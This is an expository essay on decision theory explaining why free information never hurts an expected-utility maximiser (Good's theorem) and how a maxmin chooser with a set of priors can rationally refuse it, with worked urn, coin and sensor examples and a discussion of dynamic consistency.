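# The negative value of free information under maxmin expected utility, and what it implies for AI risk forecasts

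## Why does free information never hurt an expected-utility maximiser?

In decision theory, the value of information is what a decision is worth to someone who will see a signal, such as a test result or a forecast, before choosing, minus what the same decision is worth to them without it. If the signal is free, this value is never negative for anyone who maximises expected utility, as the textbook model of rational choice assumes. Such a person never has to turn down free information, though it may turn out to be useless.

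The guarantee depends on the decision-maker having a single probability for every event, which people often lack. On a question with no track record, they may be willing to give only a range. One well-known rule for choosing with a range, maxmin expected utility, ranks each option by its worst expected result across that range. Someone who follows this rule can strictly prefer not to receive free information, and can even pay to avoid it. Economists and philosophers disagree about whether this discredits the rule. The question also matters in practice because governments have to decide whether to commission forecasts on subjects where experts' probabilities lie far apart, such as the risks of artificial intelligence.

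### Acts, states and grapes

Most of this literature uses a framework from the American statistician Leonard Savage. A state is one way the world might be, in respects the decision-maker can't control. An act is an option, represented as a list of payoffs, one for each state. The payoffs are utilities, numbers that measure how much the decision-maker values each outcome. An act's expected utility is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by the probability of its state. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences obey a few coherence conditions chooses as if maximising expected utility with a single probability function. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) states the result compactly.

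In *Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972; first edition 1954) explains the value of an observation with the example of a shopper looking at grapes. The grapes may be poor, fair or excellent, and the shopper can buy up to three pounds.

| Act | Poor (probability 1/4) | Fair (1/2) | Excellent (1/4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Buy 1 lb | −1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
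| Buy 2 lb | −3 | 0 | 5 | 1/2 |
| Buy 3 lb | −6 | −2 | 6 | −1 |

Before tasting, the shopper's best choice is to buy one pound, which has an expected utility of 1. Now suppose the grocer offers a taste. Savage allows for five possible impressions, from bad to good, whose probabilities depend on the true quality. A plan assigns one of four amounts to each impression, so there are 1,024 possible plans. The best is to buy nothing after the worst impression, one pound after the second or third, two after the fourth and three after the fifth. Its expected utility is 161/128, or about 1.26, so the taste is worth about 0.26, and the shopper would pay up to that much for it. Seeing the quality directly would raise the expected utility to 2.

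The value of the free taste can't be negative because, in Savage's words, "the person is free to ignore the observation". Four of the 1,024 plans ignore the taste (such as "buy one pound whatever they taste like"), and these are equivalent to the four original acts. The best plan is therefore at least as good as the best original act.

### Good's theorem

The general result is usually named after I. J. Good, a British statistician who published it in a three-page note in 1967. He was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer, which Torsell retells. A punter is thinking of backing a horse called Eclipse. The horse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride, and another given everything known about the race, including the jockey. Ayer was attacking the view that a probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence. Both figures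 are correct on that view, so Ayer asked why anyone would rather base a bet on the second.

Good answered that using more evidence has an expected payoff at least as high as using less. He made no great claim to originality, and others had made similar arguments before him. According to Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge*, Frank Ramsey sketched a version of the theorem in two manuscript pages from the 1920s. Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931, and Savage gave a proof in his 1954 book. Good also cited Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961), which covers the value of sample information.

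The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the decision-maker will see one of several signals, numbered k, and can choose among several acts, numbered j. Write g(k, j) for the probability of signal k multiplied by the expected utility of act j given signal k. Adding g(k, j) over all the signals gives back the ordinary expected utility of act j. Someone who must choose without the signal therefore gets

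maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j),

the best of the averages. Someone who sees the signal picks the best act for each k separately, and expects

Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j),

the average of the bests. Let j* be the act that is best without the signal. After any signal k, the best available act does at least as well as j*, so maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ g(k, j*). Add these inequalities up over k and the second expression is at least as large as the first. The two are equal only if some single act is best, or tied for best, after every signal that might arrive. Otherwise the gain is strict.

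*Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) gives an example with two urns. Urn X holds ten black marbles and urn Y holds ten white ones. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn, then draws a marble from it. The decision-maker may take or decline a bet that pays 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. The free signal is the name of the urn.

| | Urn X (probability 1/2) | Urn Y (1/2) | Average |
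|---|---|---|---|
| Bet | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Don't bet | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best act in each column | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |

Without the signal, the decision-maker's best choice is to bet, for an expected payoff of 1. Learning the urn raises the expected payoff by 0.5, to 1.5, because the decision-maker can bet after hearing "X" and decline after hearing "Y".

This is a claim about expectations before the signal arrives. Bradley and Steele point out that the decision-maker may be unlucky and hear "Y", in which case the prospect drops from 1 to 0. That risk does not make listening a mistake, because the marble was going to be white anyway and hearing "Y" lets the decision-maker avoid losing the stake.

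Ramsey explained the theorem with a graph, as did Savage. Let p be the probability of black. The bet has an expected payoff of 4p − 1 and declining pays 0, so the decision is worth the larger of the two. Plotted against p, that value is flat at zero up to p = 1/4 and then climbs in a straight line. The graph is convex, meaning it bends upwards. A signal moves p to one of several new probabilities, which must average out to the old one. On a convex graph, the average height at the new probabilities can never be lower than the height at the old one.

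The graph also shows when a signal is worthless. Bradley and Steele vary their case so that urn X holds eight black marbles and two white, and urn Y the reverse. Learning which urn it is then moves p from 0.5 to 0.8 or 0.2. At 0.8 the bet is worth 2.2, at 0.2 it is not worth taking, and the average is 1.1, still slightly better than 1. If the split is seven and three instead, p moves to 0.7 or 0.3. Both lie on the sloping part of the graph, so the decision-maker bets either way and the signal adds nothing.

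### What "free" has to mean

Counterexamples come to mind quickly. Imagine a taxi driver who is taking passengers to a mystery play and could spoil it by telling them how it ends. The passengers might well pay him to keep quiet. They might be expected-utility maximisers too, and there would be no contradiction, because the driver's information isn't free in the sense the theorem needs. A signal is free when the decision-maker can ignore it, when it leaves the payoff of every act in every state as it was, and when nobody else acts differently because the decision-maker has it. The driver's remark fails on payoffs: an evening at a whodunit is worth less to someone who knows who did it. (It is also rather hard to ignore.)

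Medical tests raise the same issue more seriously. Huntington's disease is a fatal inherited brain disorder, and the child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of carrying the mutation. A genetic test can show whether they carry it years before symptoms appear, but there is no cure. Many people at risk decline the test. The result would help them plan for children and money, but a bad result would also make the years before symptoms worse. Someone who includes that harm in the payoffs can refuse the test and still maximise expected utility.

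Savage imagined a patient in a similar position, and thought that "we might extol the person's rationality" for not wanting to know. He also admitted that this reading could seem forced, and that worry is fair. If any refusal can be explained by hidden dread, nothing people do can ever conflict with the theorem. This is a good reason to work with urns and small bets, where the news won't distress anyone and learning it doesn't change the payoffs.

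The condition that other people don't react to what you learn matters just as much. Someone may decline a genetic test because an insurer could ask for the result and raise the premium. The harm then comes from the insurer's response, not from the knowledge itself. Finding out must also leave the thing being checked unchanged. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until the crucial moment. He is sure it's dry because he has already lit it to check, so it can't be used again.

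Skyrms also points out that the proof assumes people who see the signal will update correctly on it and then choose the best act, and that they are certain of this beforehand. A compulsive loser, who updates correctly but then picks the worst act, would do well to avoid evidence. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that even agents who are merely unsure whether they will update by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability on new evidence, can be rationally required to reject free, relevant information. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" without its presuppositions.

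The theorem also assumes Savage's version of expected utility, in which the probabilities of the states don't depend on the act. Skyrms shows that it fails in evidential decision theory, which judges an act partly by what choosing it would indicate about the world. His example is a variant of Newcomb's problem. A fairly reliable predictor has put a million dollars in an opaque box only if she expected the chooser to take that box alone and leave behind a visible thousand dollars. An evidential decision theorist would refuse a free look inside the opaque box. After looking, he would take both boxes whatever he saw, and being someone who takes both boxes is evidence that the million isn't there.

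Each of these exceptions works by changing the payoffs, the state, someone's behaviour or the theory of expected utility itself. Under maxmin expected utility, a decision-maker can refuse free information without any of these changes, even when the bet is fixed, the signal affects nothing and they update without error. The refusal arises because they use a set of probabilities instead of a single one.

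### Unknown odds

Gilboa and Schmeidler motivate maxmin expected utility with an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961. Two urns each hold 100 balls. Urn A has 50 black and 50 red balls, while urn B has black and red balls in undisclosed proportions. A correct bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn wins $100. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on, but prefer to bet on urn A.

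No single probability function fits those preferences. Someone who would rather bet on black from A than on black from B must think black from B has a probability below one half, and the same goes for red. But the ball from B is certainly black or red, so the two probabilities must add up to 1.

Ambiguity is uncertainty about which probabilities are the right ones, as with urn B. Urn A involves only risk, because its odds are known. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, considered the preference for known odds deliberate and orderly rather than a mistake, and held that many reasonable people don't wish to conform to Savage's axioms in such cases. He wrote that they act "as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely" than their best estimates suggest, though they don't expect the worst. *Ellsberg 1961* (Moscati, 2024) surveys the experimental and theoretical literature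 that grew out of the article.

The best-known formal rule for such choices is the one in Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, a working paper that reached its published form in 1989. In place of one probability distribution the decision-maker has a set of them, the prior set. The rule gives each act the lowest expected utility that it has under any distribution in the set, and the decision-maker picks the act for which this number is highest. In symbols, the value of an act f is

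min over P in C of E_P[u(f)],

where C is the prior set, u is utility and E_P is the expectation under the distribution P. Philosophers and statisticians know the same rule as gamma-maximin. If the set has only one member, it is ordinary expected utility, and Good's theorem applies as before.

Suppose the prior set for urn B contains every probability of black from 0.3 to 0.7, and that winning is worth 1 and losing 0. A bet on black is then worth 0.3. A bet on red is also worth 0.3, because its worst case is a 0.7 probability of black. A bet on either colour from urn A is worth 0.5, which reproduces Ellsberg's pattern. The worst case depends on the act being evaluated, so the decision-maker does not apply a single pessimistic forecast to every act.

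If a fair coin decides which colour to back in urn B, the chance of winning is exactly one half whatever the urn contains. The mixture is therefore worth 0.5, although each bet on its own is worth only 0.3. An act whose ambiguous parts offset each other in this way is called a hedge. Mixing two equally good acts may benefit a worst-case chooser a lot, but it never benefits an expected-utility maximiser.

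The axioms of Gilboa and Schmeidler allow this. Under uncertainty aversion, a mixture of two equally good acts is at least as good as either. Certainty-independence requires that mixing two acts in the same proportion with a sure payoff never reverses the preference between them. It replaces a stronger condition in standard theory that rules out any benefit from hedging. Together with some routine conditions, these axioms hold exactly when the decision-maker can be represented as following the maxmin rule with some closed and convex set of priors. The preferences determine that set uniquely, except in the trivial case of someone indifferent between all acts. A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of any two distributions in it.

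The theorem covers only a single choice. To assess the value of information, we also need a rule for updating a set of distributions after a signal. The usual rule is prior-by-prior updating, which applies Bayes' rule separately to every distribution that gave the signal a non-zero probability and keeps all the results. Bradley and Steele call this generalised conditioning and regard it as the most natural extension of Bayes' rule.

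Suppose a friend glimpses the ball from urn B and names its colour, and she is right eight times in ten whichever colour it is. If she says "black", a prior probability of 0.3 for black rises to about 0.63 and one of 0.7 rises to about 0.90, so the range moves up and narrows. If she says "red", the range falls to between about 0.10 and 0.37.

With Bradley and Steele's stakes, a bet on that ball pays 3 for black and −1 for red. Without the friend's report, the bet has a worst-case expected payoff of 0.2, so a maxmin chooser takes it. With her report, the chooser bets if she says "black" and declines if she says "red". Before she speaks, that policy has an expected payoff of 0.58 at the pessimistic end of the range and more everywhere else. Her report is therefore worth 0.38 to a maxmin chooser, the difference between 0.58 and 0.2.

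But a maxmin chooser isn't guaranteed a gain like this. In this example, someone sure that black had a probability of 0.7 would bet even after hearing "red", and would value the decision at 1.8 with or without the friend's report. They would value the maxmin chooser's policy at only 1.62, so in their view the report makes the maxmin chooser worse off. The maxmin chooser gains here because the distribution that sets the maxmin value, at the other end of the range, happens to be one under which the report helps. Good's proof uses a single distribution both to weigh the signals beforehand and to choose the act afterwards. A maxmin chooser may weigh the signals with one distribution and choose the act with another, and with other urns that is enough to make the signal worth refusing.

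## How can a worst-case chooser prefer not to know?

Bradley and Steele produce the refusal of free information by changing one detail of their two-urn example. The urns still hold ten marbles each, ten black and ten white in total, but the decision-maker no longer knows how the colours are split. Urn X might hold anywhere from zero to ten black marbles, and urn Y holds the rest. The fair coin, the bet (3 for black, −1 for white) and the free signal (the name of the urn) are unchanged.

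Without the signal, black has a probability of exactly 0.5 however the colours are split, because half of the twenty marbles are black and each marble is equally likely to be drawn. The bet therefore has an expected value of 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 under every distribution in the prior set, so its worst-case expected value is also 1. Declining is worth 0, so a maxmin chooser bets.

Now suppose the chooser first hears that the coin picked urn X. The name gives no clue to what is in the urn, so every split is still possible. After prior-by-prior updating, the probability of black can be anything from 0, if X is all white, to 1, if X is all black, so the bet could be worth anything from −1 to 3. Declining is still worth 0, which is better than the worst case of −1, so the chooser declines. The chooser also declines if the coin picks urn Y, for the same reason.

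Bradley and Steele assume sophisticated choice, which means choosing now by correctly predicting what one will choose later and treating that as fixed. Before the coin lands, the chooser can predict that they will decline the bet if they listen, whichever name comes up, and take it if they don't. Listening is therefore worth 0 and not listening is worth 1, so the value of the information is −1. The chooser would pay any fee below 1 to avoid hearing X or Y, even a fee of 0.9, which is nine tenths of their expected winnings.

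### How the signal breaks a hedge

The reason is easiest to see if we write down what the bet is worth for different contents of urn X.

| Black marbles in X | Bet if the coin picks X | Bet if the coin picks Y | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| 8 | 2.2 | −0.2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 2.2 | 1 |
| 0 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Worst case in each column | −1 | −1 | 1 |

If X holds b black marbles, the bet is worth 0.4b − 1 when the coin picks X and 3 − 0.4b when it picks Y. The average is 1 whatever b is. Every black marble missing from X is in Y, so it lowers the bet's value on X and raises its value on Y by the same amount. The bet is therefore a hedge that combines a very ambiguous bet on X with an equally ambiguous bet on Y.

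The hedge works only while the marble could come from either urn. Once the chooser learns that it will come from X, the contents of Y can't make up for a bad split in X, and the chooser is left with a bet on an urn they know nothing about. The same happens if they learn that it will come from Y.

Bradley and Steele also describe the prior set as a committee that values each act at the lowest figure any member gives. Mrs. Black is certain that all the black marbles are in X, and Mr. White is certain that all the white marbles are in X. Before the coin lands, every member values the bet at 1. If the coin picks X, Mr. White values the bet at −1 and the committee declines. If it picks Y, Mrs. Black objects instead, so the distribution that gives the bet its lowest value after one signal gives it its highest value after the other.

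It is puzzling that the committee would rather not hear the name of the urn, because no member choosing alone would have a reason to avoid it. Each member has a single probability for everything, so by Good's theorem none of them could expect to do worse by hearing the name. Mrs. Black would bet on X and decline Y, for an expected payoff of 1.5. Mr. White would do the reverse and also expect 1.5. A member who thinks the colours are evenly split would bet either way and expect 1, the same as without the signal. So nobody on the committee thinks the signal does harm, and some think it helps a lot.

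Bradley and Steele reply that the members agree only about what would happen if each of them controlled the later choice, and none of them does. Mrs. Black regards the bet on X as a sure gain of 3, but she knows that the committee will turn it down. She therefore expects 0 if the committee hears the name and 1 if it doesn't. Mr. White reaches the same figures from the opposite belief, as does every member whose belief lies between theirs, so they all agree that the committee should not hear the name.

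A simple inequality lies behind this. Let a(P) and b(P) be two quantities that both depend on which distribution P is right. Then

min over P of [a(P) + b(P)] ≥ min over P of a(P) + min over P of b(P).

The left side uses one distribution P for both quantities, so a P that makes a very low may make b high. The right side uses the worst distribution for each quantity separately. The two sides are equal when a single distribution is worst for both, and the gap can be large when a and b move in opposite directions as P changes. In the urn example, a is half the value of the bet given X and b is half its value given Y. The left side is 1, and the right side is −½ − ½ = −1.

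This is also where Good's proof fails, because an act's worst-case values after each signal need not average to its worst-case value beforehand. The bet's worst-case value is 1 before the signal and −1 after either signal, so a chooser who picks the best act after every signal may still end up with a value below 1.

Ambiguity alone doesn't make free information harmful. The friend's report on the ball from urn B was worth having because the bet was simply on black. The worst case was a low proportion of black balls both before and after she spoke, so her report didn't undo any hedge.

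### Two ways to value the signal in advance

To decide whether to listen, the chooser needs a value for the whole branch of the decision tree that begins with listening. Under maxmin there are two ways to calculate this value, and they sometimes give different results.

One is to value the plan. The chooser works out which act they will pick after each signal, treats the result as one large act, and applies the original prior set to it. Write fₖ for the act they will pick after signal k. The value of listening is then

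min over P of Σₖ P(k) · E_P[fₖ | k],

where P(k) is the probability of signal k under P and the last term is the expected payoff of fₖ given that signal, also under P. A single distribution supplies all the numbers. This is how Bradley and Steele calculate it.

The other is to fold back. The chooser first gives each signal a value Vₖ, the worst-case value that fₖ will have once the signal has arrived. They then take the worst case over the signals themselves:

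min over P of Σₖ P(k) · Vₖ, where Vₖ = min over Q of E_Q[fₖ | k].

Here a different distribution Q can set the value after each signal, and another distribution P can set the probabilities of the signals. Folding back never gives a higher figure than valuing the plan. Vₖ is the lowest expected payoff that fₖ has after signal k under any distribution, so it can't exceed the expected payoff under the P in the other formula.

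In the two-urn problem, both methods give 0 because the chooser will decline after either name, and declining pays 0 whatever the urns contain. To see the methods give different values, suppose the chooser knows something about the split.

| Black marbles that X may hold | Value without the signal | Choice after either name | Listening, valuing the plan | Listening, folding back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
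| Exactly 5 | 1 | Bet | 1 | 1 |
| 4 to 6 | 1 | Bet | 1 | 0.6 |
| 3 to 7 | 1 | Bet | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 to 8 | 1 | Decline | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 10 | 1 | Decline | 0 | 0 |

If the range is 3 to 7, the chooser thinks the bet is worth between 0.2 and 1.8 after hearing "X", so they take it. They also take it after hearing "Y", so the signal doesn't change what they do. Someone who values the plan sees that if they listen, they will bet whichever name they hear. That plan is worth 1, so they don't mind hearing the name. Someone who folds back expects to hold a bet worth only 0.2 after either name, and would pay up to 0.8 to avoid hearing it.

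The two methods therefore measure different losses. When the chooser values the plan, listening can cause a loss only if it changes what they choose. Folding back also counts the loss from valuing the same choice more pessimistically. In the table, the value of the plan stays at 1 until the range is wide enough to make the chooser decline, then drops straight to 0. The folded-back value starts falling as soon as there is any ambiguity about the split.

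*Preferences for partial information and ambiguity* (Li 2020) uses folding back and gives an example in which the chooser has no decision left to make. Another of Ellsberg's urns holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and 60 are green or yellow in unknown proportions. The chooser holds a bet that pays 1 if a ball drawn from the urn is green or yellow. The chance of winning is exactly 2/3, so the bet is worth 2/3. Before learning the result, the chooser will hear whether the ball is yellow. This is partial information, a signal that narrows down the state without revealing every payoff.

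If the ball is yellow, the bet wins and is worth 1. If it isn't, the ball is red or green, and in the worst case the urn has no green balls, so the bet is worth 0. The chooser then folds back, using the worst probabilities for those two pieces of news. In the worst case the urn has no yellow balls, which makes "not yellow" certain. The value of the same bet therefore falls from 2/3 to 0.

To get 0, the chooser assumes an urn without yellow balls when judging how likely the bad news is, and an urn without green balls when judging how bad the news would be. No urn fits both assumptions, because sixty of the balls must be yellow or green. The marble example has the same inconsistency. When X may hold 3 to 7 black marbles, the folded-back value of 0.2 treats each urn as having only three, which leaves four of the ten black marbles unaccounted for.

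Li compares this with a bet on red or yellow. Without the signal, the bet is worth 1/3, because in the worst case all sixty unknown balls are green. With the signal, it is worth 1 after "yellow" and at least 1/3 after "not yellow", and folding back gives 1/3 again. Sixty green balls is the worst case both for the chance of good news and for the bet after bad news, so the chooser never has to combine worst cases from incompatible urns. The signal doesn't lower the bet's value because red and yellow don't offset each other as green and yellow do, so there is no hedge to lose.

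The two methods differ in what they assume a decision-maker cares about, and neither makes an arithmetic mistake. Valuing the plan assumes that only the final payoff in each state matters. Li's model allows the chooser to care how the uncertainty is resolved, and Li notes that someone who judged an act only by its final outcomes would have no such aversion to information. When a loss appears only under folding back, the information doesn't change the payoff in any state. A loss is harder to dismiss when the information changes the choice, because the chooser then turns down a bet they would otherwise have taken. The refusal in the original two-urn problem involves such a change, so it doesn't depend on accepting Li's way of valuing information.

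### When a signal is worth having but badly used

A changed choice can also reduce a signal's value without making it negative. Siniscalchi (2011), in *Dynamic choice under ambiguity*, works through such a case by valuing the plan. The approach goes back to the economist Robert Strotz, who wrote in the 1950s about people whose tastes change over time. In Strotz's words, a consistent planner picks "the best plan among those that [s]he will actually follow".

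Siniscalchi's example is abstract, but it can be told as a story about a prize behind one of two doors. Choosing the correct door pays 1 and the other pays 0. Before choosing, the decision-maker can look at a sensor that points to one of the doors. The prior set contains the two distributions below and every weighted average of them. (The numbers take his small error probability to be 0.1.)

| Sensor points | Prize is | Distribution P | Distribution Q |
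|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Left | 0.8 | 0 |
| Left | Right | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Right | Left | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Right | Right | 0 | 0.8 |

The sensor is right with probability 0.8 under both distributions, and so under every average of them. The ambiguity is about where the prize is likely to be. It is on the left with probability 0.9 under P and 0.1 under Q. Without the sensor, either door has a worst-case value of 0.1.

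Suppose the sensor points left. Under P, the probability that the prize is on the left is 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. Under Q, the sensor never points left when the prize is there, so the probability is 0. The left door therefore has a worst-case probability of 0, while the right door has a worst-case probability of about 0.11, which comes from P. A maxmin chooser opens the right door. If the sensor points right, they open the left door. They always choose the door the sensor doesn't point to, even though they know the sensor is correct four times out of five.

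This plan wins whenever the sensor is wrong, which has a probability of 0.2 under every distribution in the set, so looking at the sensor is worth 0.2, compared with 0.1 for choosing blind. Folding back gives about 0.11, still slightly better than choosing blind, so the chooser should look by either method. But a plan of following the sensor would have been worth 0.8, and the chooser would have ranked it far above the others beforehand. Following the sensor is also a hedge, because it wins with the same probability wherever the prize is more likely to be. Once the sensor points somewhere, the hedge is lost because the probability of winning by following it depends on where the prize is more likely to be.

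This example differs from the two urns in how much the chooser can guarantee without looking. Someone choosing blind between the doors has only bad options, worth 0.1 in the worst case, so even a badly used sensor helps. In the choice between the bet and no bet, the chooser already has a perfect hedge worth 1 without looking. Siniscalchi says that such a chooser may find information valuable in one problem and rationally pay to avoid it in another.

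### A coin toss that tells you nothing

In the two-urn problem, the name of the urn would tell you a good deal about the colour of the marble if you knew what the urns contained. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld, 2008) gives an example in which the signal is instead a coin toss that has nothing to do with the uncertain states. A maxmin chooser gets 0.10 by deciding without seeing the coin and 0.05 by deciding after seeing it, and so prefers not to look.

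A bet on Ellsberg's urn B reproduces those values, using the same range of 0.3 to 0.7 for the probability of black and the earlier hedge of letting a fair coin choose the colour. The chooser can either take a sure payment of 0.05 or bet on black if the coin lands heads and red if it lands tails. The bet pays 1.10 if the colour is correct and loses 0.90 if it is wrong.

| | Heads, black | Heads, red | Tails, black | Tails, red |
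|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin bet | 1.10 | −0.90 | −0.90 | 1.10 |
| Sure payment | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

If the chooser decides without seeing the coin, the hedge still holds and the bet is worth 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.10 with no ambiguity, which is more than 0.05.

If the chooser sees heads, the bet is on black. If black has probability p, the bet is worth 2p − 0.90, which ranges from −0.30 to 0.50 over the prior set. The worst case is −0.30, so the chooser takes the sure 0.05. After tails, the bet is on red and has the same range, so the chooser again takes 0.05. Both ways of valuing the signal agree because the sure payment is worth 0.05 under every distribution. The chooser would pay any fee below 0.05 to avoid seeing how the coin landed.

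Nobody with a single probability would prefer not to see the coin. Someone who thinks black has a probability of 0.5 values the bet at 0.10 after either heads or tails, so seeing the coin makes no difference to them. Someone who puts it at 0.7 would like to see the coin, because they would take the bet after heads, when it is worth 0.50, and the sure payment after tails, for an average of 0.275. Some more permissive rules for choosing with a set of probabilities never require the chooser to refuse the information.

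Seeing the coin gives the chooser no information about the ball. The probability of black ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 before the toss, and still does after heads or tails. But the probability of winning the coin bet, which was exactly 0.5 before the toss, then ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 whichever way the coin lands. Statisticians call this dilation, meaning that the range of probabilities for an event widens whichever signal arrives. The two urns are an extreme case, because learning either name widens the probability of black from exactly 0.5 to the whole range from 0 to 1. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, describe dilation as "a uniform loss of precision" and point out that it conflicts with Good's theorem.

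Someone with a single probability who gives a bet a 0.5 chance of winning, and knows that the chance will be 0.3 if a fair coin lands heads, must expect it to be 0.7 after tails, so that the two average out to 0.5. Each distribution in the prior set obeys this rule too. But the lowest probability in the set can fall whichever way the coin lands, because the lowest value after heads can come from one distribution and the lowest value after tails from another. When that happens, the maxmin chooser knows before the toss that the bet will look worse to them afterwards either way.

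This can happen even when the range is narrow. If the chooser were confident that the probability of black lay between 0.47 and 0.53, the bet's worst-case value after either result would be 0.04. That is just below the sure payment of 0.05, so they would still rather not see the coin.

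## Why can the decision-maker not simply ignore what it learns?

Savage welcomed free observations because a person can always ignore them. Someone with a set of probabilities seems able to do the same. A maxmin chooser who hears that the coin picked urn X could bet anyway, as they would have without hearing it, and then hearing it would do no harm. Bradley and Steele find this idea appealing, writing that any sensible person would surely ignore unhelpful evidence "rather than pay to remain ignorant about it".

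The advice works if the chooser has commitment, the power to fix in advance what they will do after each signal. They might sign a binding contract, or leave the choice to an agent or a machine, to use Siniscalchi's examples. They are then choosing between whole plans. Write s(k) for the act that plan s assigns to signal k. With commitment, the problem is worth

max over plans s of min over P of Σₖ P(k) · E_P[s(k) | k].

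Some of these plans assign the same act to every signal. Such a plan gives the same utility in every state as the act would without the signal, so it has the same worst-case value. The best plan is therefore worth at least as much as the best act chosen without the signal. This is Savage's argument about the grapes again, and it holds for any number of distributions.

In the two-urn problem there are four plans. Betting regardless of which urn is named is worth 1, and always declining is worth 0. Betting only if urn X is named has a worst case of −0.5, because X may be all white, and betting only if Y is named is just as bad. The best plan ignores the name, so the signal is worth 0 to a committed chooser instead of −1. Commitment also helps in the problem with two doors and a sensor. A committed chooser can follow the sensor, which raises the value of the problem from 0.1 to 0.8, so looking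 at the sensor is worth 0.7. Without commitment, looking was worth only 0.1.

(Commitment doesn't rescue someone who folds back, because their loss can arise even when they have no choice left to make.)

Without commitment, the decision-maker chooses again after hearing "X". They can still ignore the signal and bet, but they now rank betting below not betting. An expected-utility maximiser never has this problem, because if ignoring the signal is the best plan, they still want to follow that plan after hearing the signal.

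Siniscalchi calls this a trade-off between information and commitment. People who don't look have in effect committed themselves, because they can't make their choice depend on something they don't know. If they look, they could follow many more plans, but only the plans they will actually carry out count. The trade-off favours not looking in the two-urn problem and looking in the sensor problem.

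### A change of mind about three colours

*Recursive multiple-priors* (Epstein and Schneider, 2003) shows the change of mind with the three-colour urn from Li's example, except that the 60 unknown balls are blue or green. The chooser thinks that between 15 and 45 of them are blue. In the prior set, red therefore has a probability of 1/3, blue has a probability between 1/6 and 1/2, and green has the remainder, also between 1/6 and 1/2. Someone draws a ball, and before betting the chooser can find out whether it is green.

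The table gives four bets, each of which pays 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses.

| Bet | Worst-case value beforehand | After "not green" | After "green" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 2/5 | 0 |
| Blue | 1/6 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Red or green | 1/2 | 2/5 | 1 |
| Blue or green | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

Suppose that only the last two bets are on offer. Before the information arrives, the chooser prefers blue-or-green, which is a perfect hedge worth 2/3 under every distribution. Red-or-green is worth only 1/2 in the worst case, because there may be as few as 15 green balls.

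Now suppose they learn that the ball isn't green. If blue had prior probability b, red now has probability (1/3)/(1/3 + b), which is 2/3 when b is 1/6 and 2/5 when b is 1/2. Blue has the remaining probability, which ranges from 1/3 to 3/5. The worst-case probability of winning is therefore 2/5 for a bet on red and 1/3 for a bet on blue, so the chooser now prefers red. If they learn instead that the ball is green, both bets win and the choice doesn't matter.

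A chooser who foresees this knows that they will end up with red-or-green if they listen, which is worth 1/2 beforehand, and blue-or-green if they don't, which is worth 2/3. Listening therefore makes them worse off by 1/6. Folding back also gives 1/2, because an urn with 45 blue balls is the worst case both for the news and for the bet on red after it. The loss disappears if the chooser can commit to blue in advance.

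The loss of 1/6 assumes that the chooser can't toss a coin after hearing the news. If they chose between red and blue with a fair coin, they would win half the time after "not green" whatever was in the urn, which is better than 2/5. Listening would then be worth 7/12, and the loss would be 1/12. Siniscalchi excludes such tosses unless the problem lists them among the options. In the two-urn problem a coin wouldn't help, because any mixture of betting and declining still has a worst case below 0.

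### Two requirements that cannot both hold

In the three-colour urn, two principles of dynamic choice conflict. Dynamic consistency requires that if a chooser ranks one act at least as high as another after every possible signal, they also rank it at least as high beforehand. If they also rank it strictly higher after some signal with positive probability, they must rank it strictly higher beforehand. The chooser here strictly prefers red-or-green to blue-or-green after "not green" and is indifferent between the two bets after "green". Dynamic consistency therefore requires them to prefer red-or-green from the start, but they preferred blue-or-green.

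A dynamically consistent decision-maker who values plans as wholes has no reason to refuse free information. After each signal, they pick an act that they rank at least as high as the one they would have chosen without the signal. By dynamic consistency, they also rank the resulting plan at least as high as that uninformed choice before the signal arrives. *Recursive objective and subjective multiple priors* (Ceron and Vergopoulos, 2020) lists this among the attractions of dynamic consistency, along with immunity to sequences of bets that guarantee a loss.

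The other principle is consequentialism, which in dynamic choice requires that preferences after a signal depend only on what can still happen. It is unrelated to the ethical theory of the same name. Once the chooser knows that the ball isn't green, it shouldn't matter what the bets would have paid on green, so they should rank red-or-green against blue-or-green as they would red against blue. Prior-by-prior updating meets this requirement. The table shows that after "not green", adding green to a bet doesn't change its value.

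A better updating rule would not solve the problem behind the reversal, because no rule can preserve both principles if the chooser keeps Ellsberg's original preferences for red over blue and for blue-or-green over red-or-green. There are three cases.

- Suppose that after "not green" the chooser prefers red to blue. By consequentialism they also prefer red-or-green to blue-or-green at that point. After "green" the two tie, so by dynamic consistency they prefer red-or-green beforehand. They don't.
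- Suppose that they prefer blue to red. After "green" both plain bets lose, so by dynamic consistency they prefer plain blue to plain red beforehand. They don't.
- Suppose that they are indifferent. Then they are indifferent beforehand in both pairs, and they aren't in either.

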